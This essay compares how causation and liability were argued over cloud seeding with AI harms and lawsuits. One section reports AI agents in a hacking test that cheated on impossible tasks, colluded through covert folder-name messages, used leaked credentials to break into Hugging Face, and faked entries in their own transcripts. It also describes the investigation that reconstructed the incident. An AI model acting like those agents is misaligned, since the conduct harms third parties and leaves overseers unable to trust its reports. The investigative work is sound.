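By 2017, radar had made another kind of proof possible: looking for traces that don't occur naturally. The SNOWIE experiment in Idaho had already shown that seeding could produce snow that reached the ground. In *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020) worked out how much.

On three days in January, an aircraft flew back and forth across the wind on a track about 50 kilometres long, burning silver iodide flares upwind of two radars. Lines of snow formed behind it and drifted over the mountains, and the team tracked them by radar to the snow gauges. On 20 January, one gauge recorded nothing before the lines arrived, 0.28 millimetres of water in the 38 minutes they took to pass, and nothing afterwards. The day before, when light snow was already falling, the lines roughly doubled the snowfall rate at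 two gauges.

The team used the gauge readings to convert radar echoes into amounts of snow across the whole area. The three flights yielded 100, 196 and 275 acre-feet of water from 20, 86 and 24 minutes of seeding. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) These totals are less certain than the lines. On 31 January, two gauges stood side by side as the seeded snow passed. One recorded a distinct burst, while the other recorded steady snowfall with no noticeable increase.

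Friedrich and colleagues could isolate the seeded snow because little or no natural snow was falling. In a heavy storm, natural snowfall would have hidden the lines of seeded snow. The experiment therefore shows that seeding makes snow and how much it made on three favourable days, but not how much it adds over a winter. Friedrich told the University of Colorado Boulder (2020) that estimates of the extra snowfall range from nothing to 50%.

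Wyoming's randomised trial could at best have estimated seeding's average effect over many storms, without identifying which snow was artificial. A state deciding whether to pay for seeding needs that average. A landowner whose field has flooded needs evidence about one storm, whatever standard of proof a court applies. By tracking a plume, SNOWIE could show that a particular flight produced a particular band of snow, but most storms have no research radar pointed at them.

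### Proving that seeding did not cause a flood

Operators face the reverse problem when a disaster follows seeding. On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. More than 250 millimetres of rain fell in parts of the United Arab Emirates and Oman within 24 hours, and about 200 people died across five countries, according to the Middle East Institute. Many people blamed the Emirates' cloud seeding.

The records did not settle whether any seeding took place. According to ABC News' *Speculation 'cloud seeding' caused Dubai record rainfall refuted by experts* (2024), several reports quoted meteorologists at the national weather centre as saying that six or seven seeding flights took place before the rain. Flight-tracking data showed one aircraft linked to the programme flying around the country the day before. But the centre's deputy director told CNBC that it did no seeding before or during the storm.

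Scientists could answer the more important question, whether seeding caused the rain, without knowing how many flights there were. Forecasters had predicted the storm well in advance, and it also drenched countries that weren't accused of seeding. World Weather Attribution, a group that studies how climate change affects extreme weather, pointed out that seeding does not add water to the air, and that unusually moist air was the main cause of the rain. Bloomberg (2024) reports that the group therefore concluded that seeding had "no significant influence".

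The amounts of water involved also make seeding an implausible cause. The most productive SNOWIE flight yielded about 340,000 cubic metres of water, enough to cover about 1.4 square kilometres to a depth of 250 millimetres. The comparison is rough because the Emirates seed warmer clouds with salts, but a method would have to produce thousands of times more water to flood a country.

World Weather Attribution did find another human influence, estimating that climate change had made the rain 10 to 40% heavier than it would have been in a similar El Niño year before industrialisation. The study had more caveats than usual for the group, according to Axios' *Dubai deluge was amplified by climate change, study finds* (2024). Dubai had a comparable downpour of more than 240 millimetres in March 2016, according to the University of Reading's *'Cloud seeding did not cause Dubai floods', expert says*.

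People online made the same accusation against Rainmaker after a flash flood killed more than 130 people in central Texas on 4 July 2025, and some threatened its founder. The company had seeded two clouds more than 100 miles away two days earlier. In this case nobody disputed the flight. Rainmaker disclosed the time, the place and the amount of silver iodide, about 70 grams, and said the clouds had broken up within hours. Meteorologists traced the flood to a large mass of tropical moisture, partly the remains of Tropical Storm Barry. The company's openness helped, but the main defence was again that seeding is too weak and too brief to have caused the flood.

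If a government cooled the planet by releasing reflective particles and the monsoon failed in the third year, nobody could dismiss the connection by saying the intervention was too small. But proving the connection would mean relying on computer models of a world without the particles, because treating the whole planet would leave no region to use as a control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Software can leave much better evidence than clouds do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

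The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. They began leaving one another messages in folder names there. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

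METR had those messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

They could therefore follow the break-in step by step. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent discovered that a specially made dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. Another agent confirmed this, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on the company's servers.

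The reasoning records also gave evidence of motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many had already worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that proves a successful break-in, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. No weather record contains this kind of evidence, although an agent's written reasoning may not be a full account of why it acted.

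Some of the evidence was missing or false. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had been reset, and some agents had exchanged messages outside the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Cloud-seeding experiments don't carry this risk of the subject falsifying the data, since a cloud cannot tamper with a rain gauge.

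Three people also could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or more, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but was not confident it would have caught them if they had.

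METR's agreement with OpenAI also kept some of the causes out of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates it covered and excluded later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. How training had produced the behaviour was out of scope too. Nobody can repeat a storm without the silver iodide, but a developer can run the same model a thousand times on solvable tasks and a thousand times on impossible ones, and compare how often it cheats. The investigators could not do this because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved, and it told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

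### Effects that leave no log

The Hugging Face break-in was like the SNOWIE flight over clouds that weren't snowing, because there was no natural background to subtract. The break-in would not have happened on its own, so the investigators only had to find out who had run the commands. Many of the effects that people fear from powerful AI also happen without AI, so investigators would have to separate AI's contribution from what would have happened anyway.

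A company may store every word of a conversation between its chatbot and a voter who later changes sides, but the log doesn't show how the person would have voted without that conversation. The voter may also have watched a debate, argued with a brother or lost a job in the meantime. Similarly, a cloud-seeding operator's flight record proves that silver iodide went into the cloud, but not how much of the rain it caused.

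Experimenters can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or not, then compare the two groups. This works better with people than with storms because people are easier to recruit, but small effects still require large samples. If voters are evenly split and the chatbot changes one vote in a hundred, a trial with the same confidence and the same 80% chance of detecting the effect needs nearly 80,000 people. An election can be decided by less than one vote in a hundred. Even a successful trial would estimate only the average effect and could not identify whose votes had changed.

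It is even harder to prove that an AI system caused job losses. Suppose an insurer buys one and dismisses 500 clerks six months later. The system may have replaced them, or managers may have already planned the cuts because business was poor. Companies that adopt AI early also differ from those that wait, just as the clouds that operators choose to seed differ from those they leave alone. And if the insurer's lower costs win customers from a rival that uses no AI, the rival may dismiss clerks too. Using the rival as a control would then understate the harm, because the AI system would have affected both companies.

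An AI developer wrongly blamed for a recession would have trouble proving it was not the cause. Defenders of cloud seeding could point to a physical limit on how much rain it can produce, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on how many jobs a powerful model can displace or how many people it can persuade.

The best chance to measure an AI model's effect on employment comes before its general release, while some companies still lack access and can serve as a comparison group. A developer could offer a new model to a random half of the companies on its waiting list and compare employment in the two halves a year later. The comparison would miss jobs lost at competitors, and it would mean little if the other half could buy a similar model elsewhere or download one.

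## Liability for damage

Fear of a lawsuit can change what an organisation does even if no plaintiff could prove the cause of the damage. On 13 October 1947 an Air Force B-17 dropped dry ice into the outer clouds of a hurricane about 415 miles east of Jacksonville, Florida, as part of Project Cirrus, a joint programme of General Electric's laboratory and the armed forces. The planners chose this storm because it had already crossed Florida and was heading out to sea. According to NOAA's *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, the crew dropped 180 pounds and saw one cloud deck begin to break up and another cloud keep growing. The next day the scientists had trouble finding the hurricane because it had turned sharply and was heading west. On 15 October it struck Savannah, Georgia, killing one person and causing about $2 million of damage in Georgia and South Carolina.

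Irving Langmuir, General Electric's most famous scientist, hurt the company's defence by announcing that he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the storm's course. The others involved were more careful. The organisers cancelled a planned press conference, according to the Science History Institute. The military denied having diverted the storm but refused to release its flight details and data, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The head of the Weather Bureau had three of his meteorologists look for an earlier hurricane that had turned in the same way without seeding. They found one, and the threats of lawsuits faded. Marquardt (2016), in *Benchmarks*, adds that later investigators found the storm had begun its turn before the plane reached it.

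No court ruled on the matter, but the threat of liability had lasting effects. Marquardt reports that General Electric, which had already handed the flying to the military, withdrew its support after Savannah, though Project Cirrus itself continued until 1952. Government scientists did not experiment on another hurricane for eleven years, and then they tested their equipment quietly. Project Stormfury later seeded only storms with less than a 10% chance of reaching land within a day. General Electric was easily deterred because it was rich and weather control was a sideline. Small rainmaking firms had fewer assets to lose and no other business to protect, and commercial seeding boomed in the same years.

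### Stopping the seeding

People who sued asked for damages (money for harm already done) or an injunction (an order to stop). A temporary injunction lasts until the full trial. To get one, a plaintiff usually has to show a serious threat of harm that money could not repair afterwards, but does not have to prove the whole case.

In 1950 the owners of the Nevele Country Club, a resort in the Catskills, asked a court to stop New York City's rainmaking, arguing that it would flood the streams and spoil the climate their guests came for. In *Slutsky v. City of New York*, Justice Pecora (1950) refused. He held that the owners had no property rights in the clouds and that their fears were "purely speculative", whereas the city had to supply about ten million people during a severe water shortage. He also accepted the evidence of the city's experts that rainfall might soon be "both induced and controlled".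 That November a violent storm hit the region. The Harvard Crimson reported that 117 plaintiffs from four counties had sued the city's rainmaker, Wallace Howell, and city officials for $1.5 million, which gave the city reason to argue that it could not control the rain.

Ranchers in West Texas had more success in court. Farmers around Fort Stockton had hired a company called Southwest Weather Research to seed thunderclouds against hail. Many of the clouds formed over the Davis Mountains, where ranchers needed the rain to grow grass. Two experts testified that seeding could not reduce the rain from a promising cloud. Another said that too many particles would leave the droplets too small to fall. Eleven witnesses described seeing a plane arrive and the cloud dissolve within ten to twenty minutes. The trial judge believed the eyewitnesses and ordered the company to stop.

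The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, in *Southwest Weather Research, Inc. v. Rounsaville* (1958), upheld the injunction and held that a landowner is entitled to the rain that "Nature, in her caprice, may provide" from the clouds over his land. But it limited the injunction to the land of eight named ranchers, because nobody had proved harm anywhere else. Justice Norvell (1959), in *Southwest Weather Research, Inc. v. Jones*, left that injunction in place for the Texas Supreme Court without deciding the factual dispute about the clouds. He wrote that the only question was whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, and that because the testimony conflicted, the judge had not. The injunction was meant to preserve the status quo until a full trial, which never took place.

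The ranchers' comparison of the clouds before and after seeding was weak evidence. The meteorologist Arnett Dennis puts the lifetime of a typical thunderstorm cell at twenty or thirty minutes, so some of those clouds would have disappeared without seeding. The ranchers won because the company admitted that it was trying to change the clouds over their land and said it would continue unless a court stopped it. They could also see the planes. If the company had seeded at night, or fifty miles upwind, the ranchers would have had little evidence.

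### Asking for money

Damages claims went badly for the people who brought them, and American courts seem never to have made a cloud seeder pay for bad weather. Davis and St.-Amand, in *Proof of Legal Causation in Weather Modification Litigation*, count only a dozen or so seeding trials in the twenty-five years before 1974, and say that causation was the key to the defence's victory in several of them. (St.-Amand testified for the defence in the case their article describes.)

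The flood at Yuba City, California, led to one of the earliest big claims. On Christmas Eve 1955 a levee on the Feather River broke and nearly forty people died. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric had been paying for cloud seeding in the mountains upstream. In *Adams v. California*, the victims sued the state, the utility and its seeding contractor. The lawyers agreed to a trial without a jury because they doubted they could explain the technical issues to one. In 1964 the judge ruled for the seeders, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown that seeding caused the flood.

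A Michigan farmer, Michael Reinbold, took his case to a jury. In July 1972 a storm dropped golf-ball-sized hail on his fields and filled a five-inch rain gauge. He blamed Irving Krick's company, which was seeding clouds for farmers further west, and asked for $37,500. The best candidate for the cause was a generator at Holland, 145 miles away, which had released five and a half grams of silver iodide that morning. Reinbold had to prove that the silver iodide reached his farm within a few hours and that the storm would not have happened without it. Krick testified that he meant his material to work 30 to 40 miles downwind and that beyond this the plume was too thin to be useful. Reinbold's neighbours had been waiting to file their own claims, but the jury found for Krick.

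The litigation over the worst disaster never reached the question of whether seeding had caused it. On the afternoon of 9 June 1972, researchers from the South Dakota School of Mines seeded two groups of clouds with salt near Rapid City, in an experiment funded by the federal Bureau of Reclamation. That night a flash flood killed 238 people. Dennis, who worked on the project and helped prepare the legal defence, gives an account in *The Aftermath of the 1972 Rapid City Flood*. The second seeded cloud system produced about 5.5 million tonnes of rain, the most of any case in the experiment, against the 5 million predicted from its height. The first produced less than half the amount predicted from its height. The radar estimates were uncertain by 25 to 50%, so neither figure is strong evidence. The timing is better evidence for the defence, because seeding ended at 5.37 p.m. and most of the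 land that drained into the flooded creek had received only light rain by six.

The official inquiry made a worse argument, based on its calculation that the salt had collected only 1.4 tonnes of water, about a billionth of the rain. Dennis calls this figure irrelevant because the salt was meant to set off rain from water already in the cloud.

Heirs of five victims sued the federal government for $1,625,000 in *Lunsford v. United States*. American law allows people to sue the government for the negligence of its employees but not of its contractors, and the seeders were contractors. The heirs therefore argued that federal officials had supervised the experiment carelessly. After years of procedural argument, the court dismissed the case in 1982 because of federal immunity, and the parties never formally argued in court whether the seeding had made the flood worse.

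The lawsuit affected what people said about the flood. The seeders removed a discussion of how the rain had formed from their own report, and they could not answer critics in the press for fear of being sued. On the other side, two professors of meteorology told Dennis that they had declined to testify that seeding could have caused the flood. The threat of liability can make an actor more careful, as it did in Project Stormfury, but it also gives people with relevant knowledge a reason to keep quiet.

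The standard of proof is another difficulty. In an American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a region would have ten ruinous storms in a decade, and seeding raises the number to fifteen, but nobody can tell which five it caused. The chance that seeding caused any one storm is a third, so the victims of all fifteen lose their cases and the seeder pays nothing. If seeding had raised the number to twenty-five, the chance would be 60%, and the seeder might have to pay for all twenty-five, including the ten that would have happened anyway. A modest increase in a common harm therefore creates no liability, however large the total damage. Courts could instead make the seeder in the first example pay each victim a third of the loss, but they have awarded damages this way only in unusual cases.

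### Licences, insurance and strict liability

State legislatures settled on licensing, though some states later banned weather modification outright. An operator typically needs a licence to show competence, a permit for each project, and proof of insurance or of enough money to pay a claim.

A few legislatures also changed the rules of liability. Under strict liability, which American judges apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable care. Pennsylvania and West Virginia went furthest. They required licensed operators to compensate farmers for droughts and landowners for storm damage if a state board determined that the operators had caused them. Victims did not have to prove carelessness, but the board, instead of a jury, still had to determine whether the operator had caused the harm.

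Other states protected the operators. Texas declared that seeding under a licence and permit is not an abnormally dangerous activity. Colorado made seeding without a permit negligence in itself, and provided that merely releasing seeding material under an authorised project is not a trespass. A plaintiff in Colorado therefore has an easier case against an operator without a permit than against one with a permit.

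In 1974, opponents of a cloud-seeding project asked a judge in Littlefield, Texas, for an injunction, relying on the ranchers' court victory in the 1950s. The operator's lawyers replied that a later state permit law superseded the old decisions, and their experts testified that the seeding had not reduced the rain. The judge ruled for the operator. The permit system gave officials a say before the planes took off, and in return it made the operator harder to stop afterwards. AI developers have an interest in a similar exchange of oversight for legal protection. SB 813, a California bill of 2025 that did not pass, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against injury claims.

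Krick's insurer chose his lawyer and paid for the defence, so Reinbold faced an insurance company with far more experience of lawsuits than he had. The School of Mines had a $2 million policy for the effects of its seeding, while the Rapid City flood did about $160 million of damage. An insurer might have refused to cover a reckless project or charged more for it, but a policy of that size could not have paid for the disaster people feared.

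### The price of having touched the storm

In 1972, when Stormfury's results looked good, the decision analysts Howard, Matheson and North examined whether the government should seed a hurricane that was about to hit the coast. Their decision tree, in *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*, starts with the choice to seed or not. Each branch then divides into five possible changes in the storm's strongest winds over the next twelve hours, each with a probability and a cost in property damage. A 32% increase in the winds, for instance, more than triples the damage.

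They based the probabilities for an unseeded storm on past hurricanes. For a seeded storm, they also had to judge whether seeding worked. After the apparent success of seeding Hurricane Debbie, they estimated a 49% chance that seeding on average weakens hurricanes, a 49% chance that it makes no difference, and a 2% chance that it strengthens them.

| Change in strongest winds | Property damage ($ million) | Probability if not seeded | Probability if seeded | Responsibility cost if seeded (share of damage) |
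|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 335.8 | 5.4% | 3.8% | 50% |
| +16% | 191.1 | 20.6% | 14.3% | 30% |
| none | 100.0 | 48.0% | 39.2% | 5% |
| −16% | 46.7 | 20.6% | 25.5% | 0 |
| −34% | 16.3 | 5.4% | 17.2% | 0 |

Multiplying each damage figure by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $116 million without seeding and about $94 million with it, including $250,000 for the seeding. The government should therefore seed if it considers only property damage.

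The last column is unusual because it accounts for blame. A seeded storm still has an 18% chance of growing stronger before it lands, and the public would hold the government responsible even though most such storms would have grown anyway. The analysts therefore added a penalty for the government's responsibility, equal to half the damage if the winds rose by 32% and less for milder outcomes. This adds about $17 million to the cost of seeding and brings the total to $111 million. Seeding is still the better choice, but the penalty removes three quarters of its advantage. If the penalties were a third higher, not seeding would be the better choice.

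Howard and his colleagues concluded that the government should allow seeding in an emergency, but warned that it would impose a "great responsibility" on policy makers (Klima 2011). The government was lucky that it never seeded a hurricane threatening the coast, because Debbie's weakening was probably natural and the 49% estimate was therefore far too high. If seeding does nothing, a seeded storm has the same probabilities as an unseeded one, and the government would have taken the blame for storms it had not changed. The table's penalties would then come to about $23 million.

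Resources' *Hurricane modification*, written as the results were coming in, raised two concerns that the calculation leaves out. Parts of the United States depend on hurricanes for rain, and people might build more on dangerous coasts if they thought the government could tame storms. The political difficulty has also lasted. In Inside Climate News' *Can Hurricanes Be Tamed?*, the hurricane scientist Hugh Willoughby imagines a seeded storm that would have reached category 5 but lands as a category 4. People whose houses the storm destroyed would still blame the seeders, even though the seeding had weakened it.

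The analysis penalises a government for acting, but not for standing by while a hurricane destroys a city. This favours restraint even when action would help, which is a bad rule for hurricanes but perhaps a good one for a technology whose dangers nobody can yet measure. However, the officials it restrained would have gained little personally from a weaker storm, whereas an AI company earns revenue from deploying a new model and weighs that against the possible blame.

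### Lawsuits over AI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Cloud-seeding cases usually failed because plaintiffs could not prove that seeding had caused the damage, but investigators have already traced this attack step by step to OpenAI's agents. The argument is instead about fault, meaning what a careful company would have expected and done. Fault is hard to judge here because no settled professional standard exists for testing such agents. A negligence claim against Krick would have raised the same question of fault, and Reinbold would have needed other cloud seeders to testify that Krick had been careless.

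Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI a month earlier, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". A claim that a company misled the public is easier to prove than a claim that its product caused a particular death, because the state can often win by showing what the company knew and what it told its customers. A rainmaker who promised rain could have faced the same sort of claim without anyone having to prove whether he caused a particular rainfall.

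OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, which raise the old difficulty of proving causation. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in 2025, blame his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has replied that he had suicidal thoughts well before he used it. Nobody can determine from the logs what would have happened without those conversations.

Europe has gone some way towards the Pennsylvania model. From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product need not show that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, but the victim can show that it is likely, the court may presume it and leave the maker to disprove it. This addresses the difficulty of proof that defeated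 the weather plaintiffs. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job or a changed election result.

### When the damage is bigger than the company

Even with perfect proof, liability would deter too little when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to deploy a system with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If another year of testing would remove the danger at a cost of $20 billion, the testing would be worthwhile for the world but not for the company's shareholders. A start-up worth $1 billion would face an expected loss of only $10 million. Economists call a defendant that can't pay for the damage it causes "judgment-proof". Strict liability does not help, because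 the company still can't pay more than it has.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Each American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. This arrangement gives insurers a reason to inspect plants and operators a reason to care about each other's safety. AI has no equivalent so far. In 2025, the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Insurers price risks using past losses, and they have no such record for the AI disasters that matter most here.

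Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for small incidents that could have been catastrophes. The punitive damages are meant to account for harm too large to collect compensation for. Suppose a type of system has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of uncollectable damage, and a one in ten chance of causing a minor incident first. The expected uncollectable damage is $1 billion. If a court charged the developer $10 billion for each minor incident, its expected payment would also be $1 billion, so it would face the full risk while it could still pay.

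The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of incident he has in mind. But the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the damage at Hugging Face was $10 million, that would cap the award at about $90 million. Judges would also have to put a number on a catastrophe that didn't happen, and the experts would be at least as divided as those in Texas. The proposal would work best against a rich developer that has a minor incident before a major one, and would do nothing about a developer whose first serious failure is the catastrophe.

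That leaves injunctions, which courts can issue before the harm occurs. The Texas ranchers got one even though the evidence was disputed, because they could see the planes and the judge could protect their land without grounding the company everywhere. People who fear a new model usually learn of it on the day of release. They learn even less about internal deployment, a developer's use of a system within its own organisation. A court would have to block the release of a model's weights beforehand, since no order can recall copies already made.

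### Victims in another country

Foreign victims have the weakest position. They can sue a company in its home country, but an American judge may decide that another country's courts are better suited to the case. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, a federal judge in New York sent the Indian victims' claims against Union Carbide back to India, where the company settled for $470 million. The new European directive partly addresses this problem by letting victims sue an importer or representative inside the European Union if the maker is outside it. This helps with products sold in Europe, but it doesn't help a European bank harmed by a system its American owner never sold to anyone, or by a free model that an anonymous stranger has modified.

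If the actor is a government, its own courts may grant it immunity, as in the Rapid City case, and other countries' courts usually will too. The victims then depend on their government to take up the claim. This has worked for pollution. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State, and an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and in 1941 ordered controls on the smelter. But the case involved one smelter in one valley, and Canada had agreed to the arbitration. The tribunal also required "clear and convincing evidence" of serious harm, which Iran could not have provided for its complaint about stolen clouds.

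The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments accept its authority, and that consent is harder to get from a powerful state. Neither the United States nor China, home to the developers of the strongest models, accepts the Court's authority over disputes in general.

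## Secrecy and disclosure

A government can object only to an intervention it knows about. From 1967 to 1972, the US Air Force secretly seeded clouds over Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia in Operation Popeye. The planes flew from a base in Thailand, apparently without the US telling the Thai government. Accounts differ, especially on who authorised the operation. The best evidence is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974), which includes the transcript of a top-secret briefing that Pentagon officials gave two senators on 20 March 1974.

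### The test over Laos

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of mostly dirt roads through Laos. Every summer the monsoon made these roads almost impassable. The Pentagon hoped cloud seeding would make them muddy earlier in the year and keep them muddy longer.

The method was to drop burning cartridges of silver and lead iodide into the rising air inside a cloud. The particles froze supercooled droplets, which released heat. The warmed air rose faster and drew in more moist air from below, so the cloud swelled and then collapsed into a shower. The effect normally lasted about half an hour.

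The historian John Prados reports in *Mucking It Up on the Ho Chi Minh Trail* (The VVA Veteran, 2023) that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved a field test of cloud seeding on 17 September 1966. Pierre St.-Amand, the Navy scientist who later testified for the defence in a seeding lawsuit, led the team. In October the team seeded 56 clouds over southern Laos and judged 48 attempts successful. The Pentagon called the test scientifically controlled, but its officials did not mention any unseeded clouds for comparison when they described it to the senators.

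President Johnson's science advisers opposed going further. According to *Popeye the Weatherman*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations that draws on an unpublished study for the Swedish foreign ministry, they thought the results inconclusive and feared that using rainmaking as a weapon would harm international scientific cooperation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff included the operation in all three war plans they sent the president the following month.

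In January 1967 Foy Kohler, a deputy under secretary of state, described the test in a memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, which the State Department later published in the Laos volume of its *Foreign Relations* series. Kohler wrote that the Americans had carried out the test without consulting the Lao authorities, though the US ambassador knew and agreed. He reported that the Pentagon considered it a great success, but he warned that nobody could predict precisely how much rain seeding would cause or how large an area it would affect. One seeded cloud had drifted into South Vietnam and dropped nine inches of rain in four hours on an American Special Forces camp.

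Prados writes that the State Department provisionally approved the operation on the understanding that it would end if it became legally or politically controversial. The Pentagon saw this condition as an attempt to kill the operation. But the condition meant little while the operation stayed secret, because people who did not know about it could not object to it.

Prados reports that McNamara and Johnson approved the operation. In 1974 Pentagon witnesses confirmed that the Secretary of Defense had approved it and that papers had gone to the White House. They could not find out whether the White House had approved it or only received the papers, partly because some of the people involved had died. A March 1967 entry in the Pentagon Papers, quoted in The Texas Observer (1972), lists the operational phase as still needing authorisation, so the military does seem to have asked for approval.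 The witnesses said it was entirely a Defense Department operation, though other accounts say that the CIA ran it or that Henry Kissinger controlled it. Kissinger did not join the White House until 1969, two years after the operation began.

### How much rain it made

The missions began on 20 March 1967. Three WC-130 weather aircraft and two RF-4C reconnaissance jets together flew up to three sorties a day during each rainy season. By 5 July 1972 they had flown 2,602 sorties and used 47,409 cartridges, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. They worked mainly over Laos, but also dropped 1,017 cartridges over North Vietnam in 1967 and 98 in 1968. Missions over the North ended on 1 November 1968, when Johnson halted the bombing there.

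The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had raised rainfall in limited areas by up to 30% above what forecasters would have expected. There were too few weather stations to measure the increase, so the agency based its estimate on the properties of the air and the number of cartridges the planes had dropped. The estimate therefore partly assumed that the cartridges worked.

The Pentagon's more detailed evidence came from June 1971, when crews judged 1,275 of their 1,391 cartridges successful. Analysts listed 329 stretches of road that seeded rain could have reached, and photographs or visual checks confirmed significant water damage on 46 of them. Sensors along the trail detected more than 9,000 vehicles and other "logistic movers" a week at the beginning of April and fewer than 900 a week by the end of June.

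This evidence does not separate the effects of seeding from those of the monsoon, which reduces traffic every year between April and June. Traffic also fell unusually sharply in two weeks of June 1971, once during the month's busiest week of seeding and once while a typhoon was bringing heavy rain.

Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for East Asia, said that seeding had added perhaps two inches of rain where 21 were falling, and that on the ground he would not have noticed the difference. That is an increase of about 10%, a third of the agency's highest figure. The colonel who gave the briefing called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable", and said the Air Force had continued because the operation seemed to help and cost little.

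### Who knew

About 1,400 people had access to the secret over the six years. Crews logged their sorties as weather reconnaissance and filed real weather reports, but sent their seeding results through a separate secret channel. Howard Kidwell, an airman, volunteered without knowing what the work was. He recalled that officials contacted his friends and relatives in the United States, swept the briefing room for listening devices, and had him sign a statement before telling him he was going to make rain.

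The Pentagon's list of those who knew includes White House staff, the Secretary of State, the director of the CIA, senior commanders, and the chairmen of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in Congress. Senator Clifford Case, a Republican, remarked that the only members of Congress on the list were Democrats. The chairmen did not get regular updates.

Several officials and governments with good reason to know about the operation were not told. The US arms control agency did not know about it and, according to the witnesses, neither did Thailand's government. Laos had agreed to American attacks on the trail, and the Pentagon counted rainmaking as a kind of attack. Even Doolin, whose job covered Southeast Asia, first learned of the operation from a newspaper column in 1971. When he asked colleagues whether it was taking rain from Thai rice fields, they told him that it was not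 and that he should not pursue the matter.

By 1972, Herman Pollack of the State Department was leading a government panel to study weather modification and advise on American policy. The panel asked the Pentagon for information about Southeast Asia, but the Pentagon refused because the panel's members lacked the necessary clearance, so they could not find out what the existing policy was.

### Denials, leaks and a secret hearing

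The columnist Jack Anderson broke the story in March 1971, writing that Air Force rainmakers were trying to wash out the trail and had reportedly flooded some Laotian villages. Melvin Laird, by then Secretary of Defense, dismissed the story as "wild tales". Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* recounts how Representative Gilbert Gude and Senator Alan Cranston then spent ten months writing to officials and learned nothing. Senator Claiborne Pell waited three months before John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told him the information was classified. Foster had approved the idea in 1966. Pell published the whole correspondence.

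At a public hearing on 18 April 1972, J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, asked Laird about weather modification. Laird answered that "we have never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam". The statement was false, and it left out Laos, where the missions were still going on.

On 3 July 1972 Seymour Hersh reported the operation at length in the *New York Times*. The last mission flew two days later, though months of the rainy season remained. Publicity seems the most likely reason for stopping then, although the Pentagon's witnesses did not explain the timing and also mentioned a presidential decision on weather modification from about that year.

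Laird wrote to Fulbright on 28 January 1974 that he had only just learned of the seeding over North Vietnam and regretted not having known this when he testified. The committee asked to publish the letter. Laird replied that he could not release it without the Pentagon's permission, and on 22 February the Pentagon decided to keep it secret. His false statement therefore stood uncorrected in the public record for almost four months.

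At the secret hearing on 20 March, Pell kept asking why the secrecy had been so extreme, since the Pentagon had declassified the figures for its other combat missions. General Ray Furlong guessed that officials had been worried about politics, because at first the government did not discuss its attacks in Laos at all. Doolin said he would recommend releasing everything, and the committee published the transcript on 19 May.

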